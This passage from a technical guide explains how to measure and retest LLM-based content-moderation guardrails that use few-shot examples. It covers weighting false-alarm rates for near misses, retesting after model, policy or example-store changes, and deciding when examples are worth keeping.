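A test set may also contain extra near misses, meaning harmless messages that resemble violations. The developer should then measure their false-alarm rate separately and weight it by how common they really are. If the guardrail flags 20% of near misses and 0.5% of other harmless messages, and near misses make up 3% of the harmless traffic, the overall rate is

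0.03 × 20% + 0.97 × 0.5% ≈ 1.1%

If near misses made up half of the harmless test messages, the unweighted rate would be 10.25%, over nine times too high.

### When to repeat the test

OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* advises developers to add tests with representative inputs before changing a prompt in a live system. A guardrail with examples also needs a new test when the model, the policy or the store of examples changes, even if nobody has edited the prompt.

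A new model may respond differently to the same examples in the same order. Anthropic tells developers to treat any technique that names a specific model as measured on that model, and to retest it before using it on another. An upgrade can also change how the system obtains its verdict. Developers used to write the first words of Claude's reply so that the next word had to be a label, but Claude 4.6 and later models reject such requests. On several of the newest Claude models, including Opus 5.5, reasoning is always on, so an upgrade from an older model may add reasoning to a prompt that the developer tested without it.

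A new policy can make old examples wrong, because their labels still follow the old rules. The same problem arises when a developer adopts someone else's policy, such as the teen-safety policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026). The developer needs to check each example against the new rules before running the test again. OpenAI's *Prompting* recommends collecting examples in one compact block that is easy to scan and update, which makes this check easier.

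The example store matters most when the guardrail retrieves examples for each message. Suppose moderators add 2,000 abusive messages to the store after a coordinated attack. The guardrail may then retrieve mostly harmful examples for harmless messages on the same topic, even though the model, policy and instructions have not changed. A developer can save a numbered version of the store, test each update on a fixed set of messages, and return to the previous version if false alarms rise.

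A smaller test is enough for routine updates. The developer can run the current prompt and the version without examples on the full test set and read the messages whose verdicts changed. The version without examples stays in the comparison because a better model may no longer need them.

### When examples are worth keeping

Examples have the best chance of helping a model that does badly without them. The test should show whether they correct the model's judgments or only get it to answer in the right format, because a formatting problem may have a simpler solution. When Llama Guard's developers asked its base model, Llama 2 7B, to classify texts without examples, it produced only malformed answers, and they recorded its AUPRC as zero. That score doesn't measure how well the model recognised harmful text.

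Current systems often have better ways than examples to control output format. Anthropic recommends structured outputs or a field that accepts only the valid labels, which set the format without showing the model verdicts that could bias its next one. Examples remain useful for format where these tools aren't available, as with some small models that developers run themselves.

An unusual policy is the strongest reason to keep examples. Even models trained to apply written policies make many mistakes. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives the larger version's accuracy as 46.3% on a test with several policies at once, where an answer counts only if it is right under all of them. This understates the model's accuracy on any single policy. For example, 86% accuracy on each of five independent policies would produce about the same figure. But the model still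 has room for improvement, and a few borderline cases might explain a local rule better than another paragraph would.

The developer should first try to write down, as a rule, what each example is meant to teach. If the roller-coaster forum's policy is to block wishes for a park's destruction, the developer can write that into the prompt and add that angry reviews are allowed. The developer can then test the rule with and without the example, and keep the example only if it still reduces misses at an acceptable false-alarm rate.
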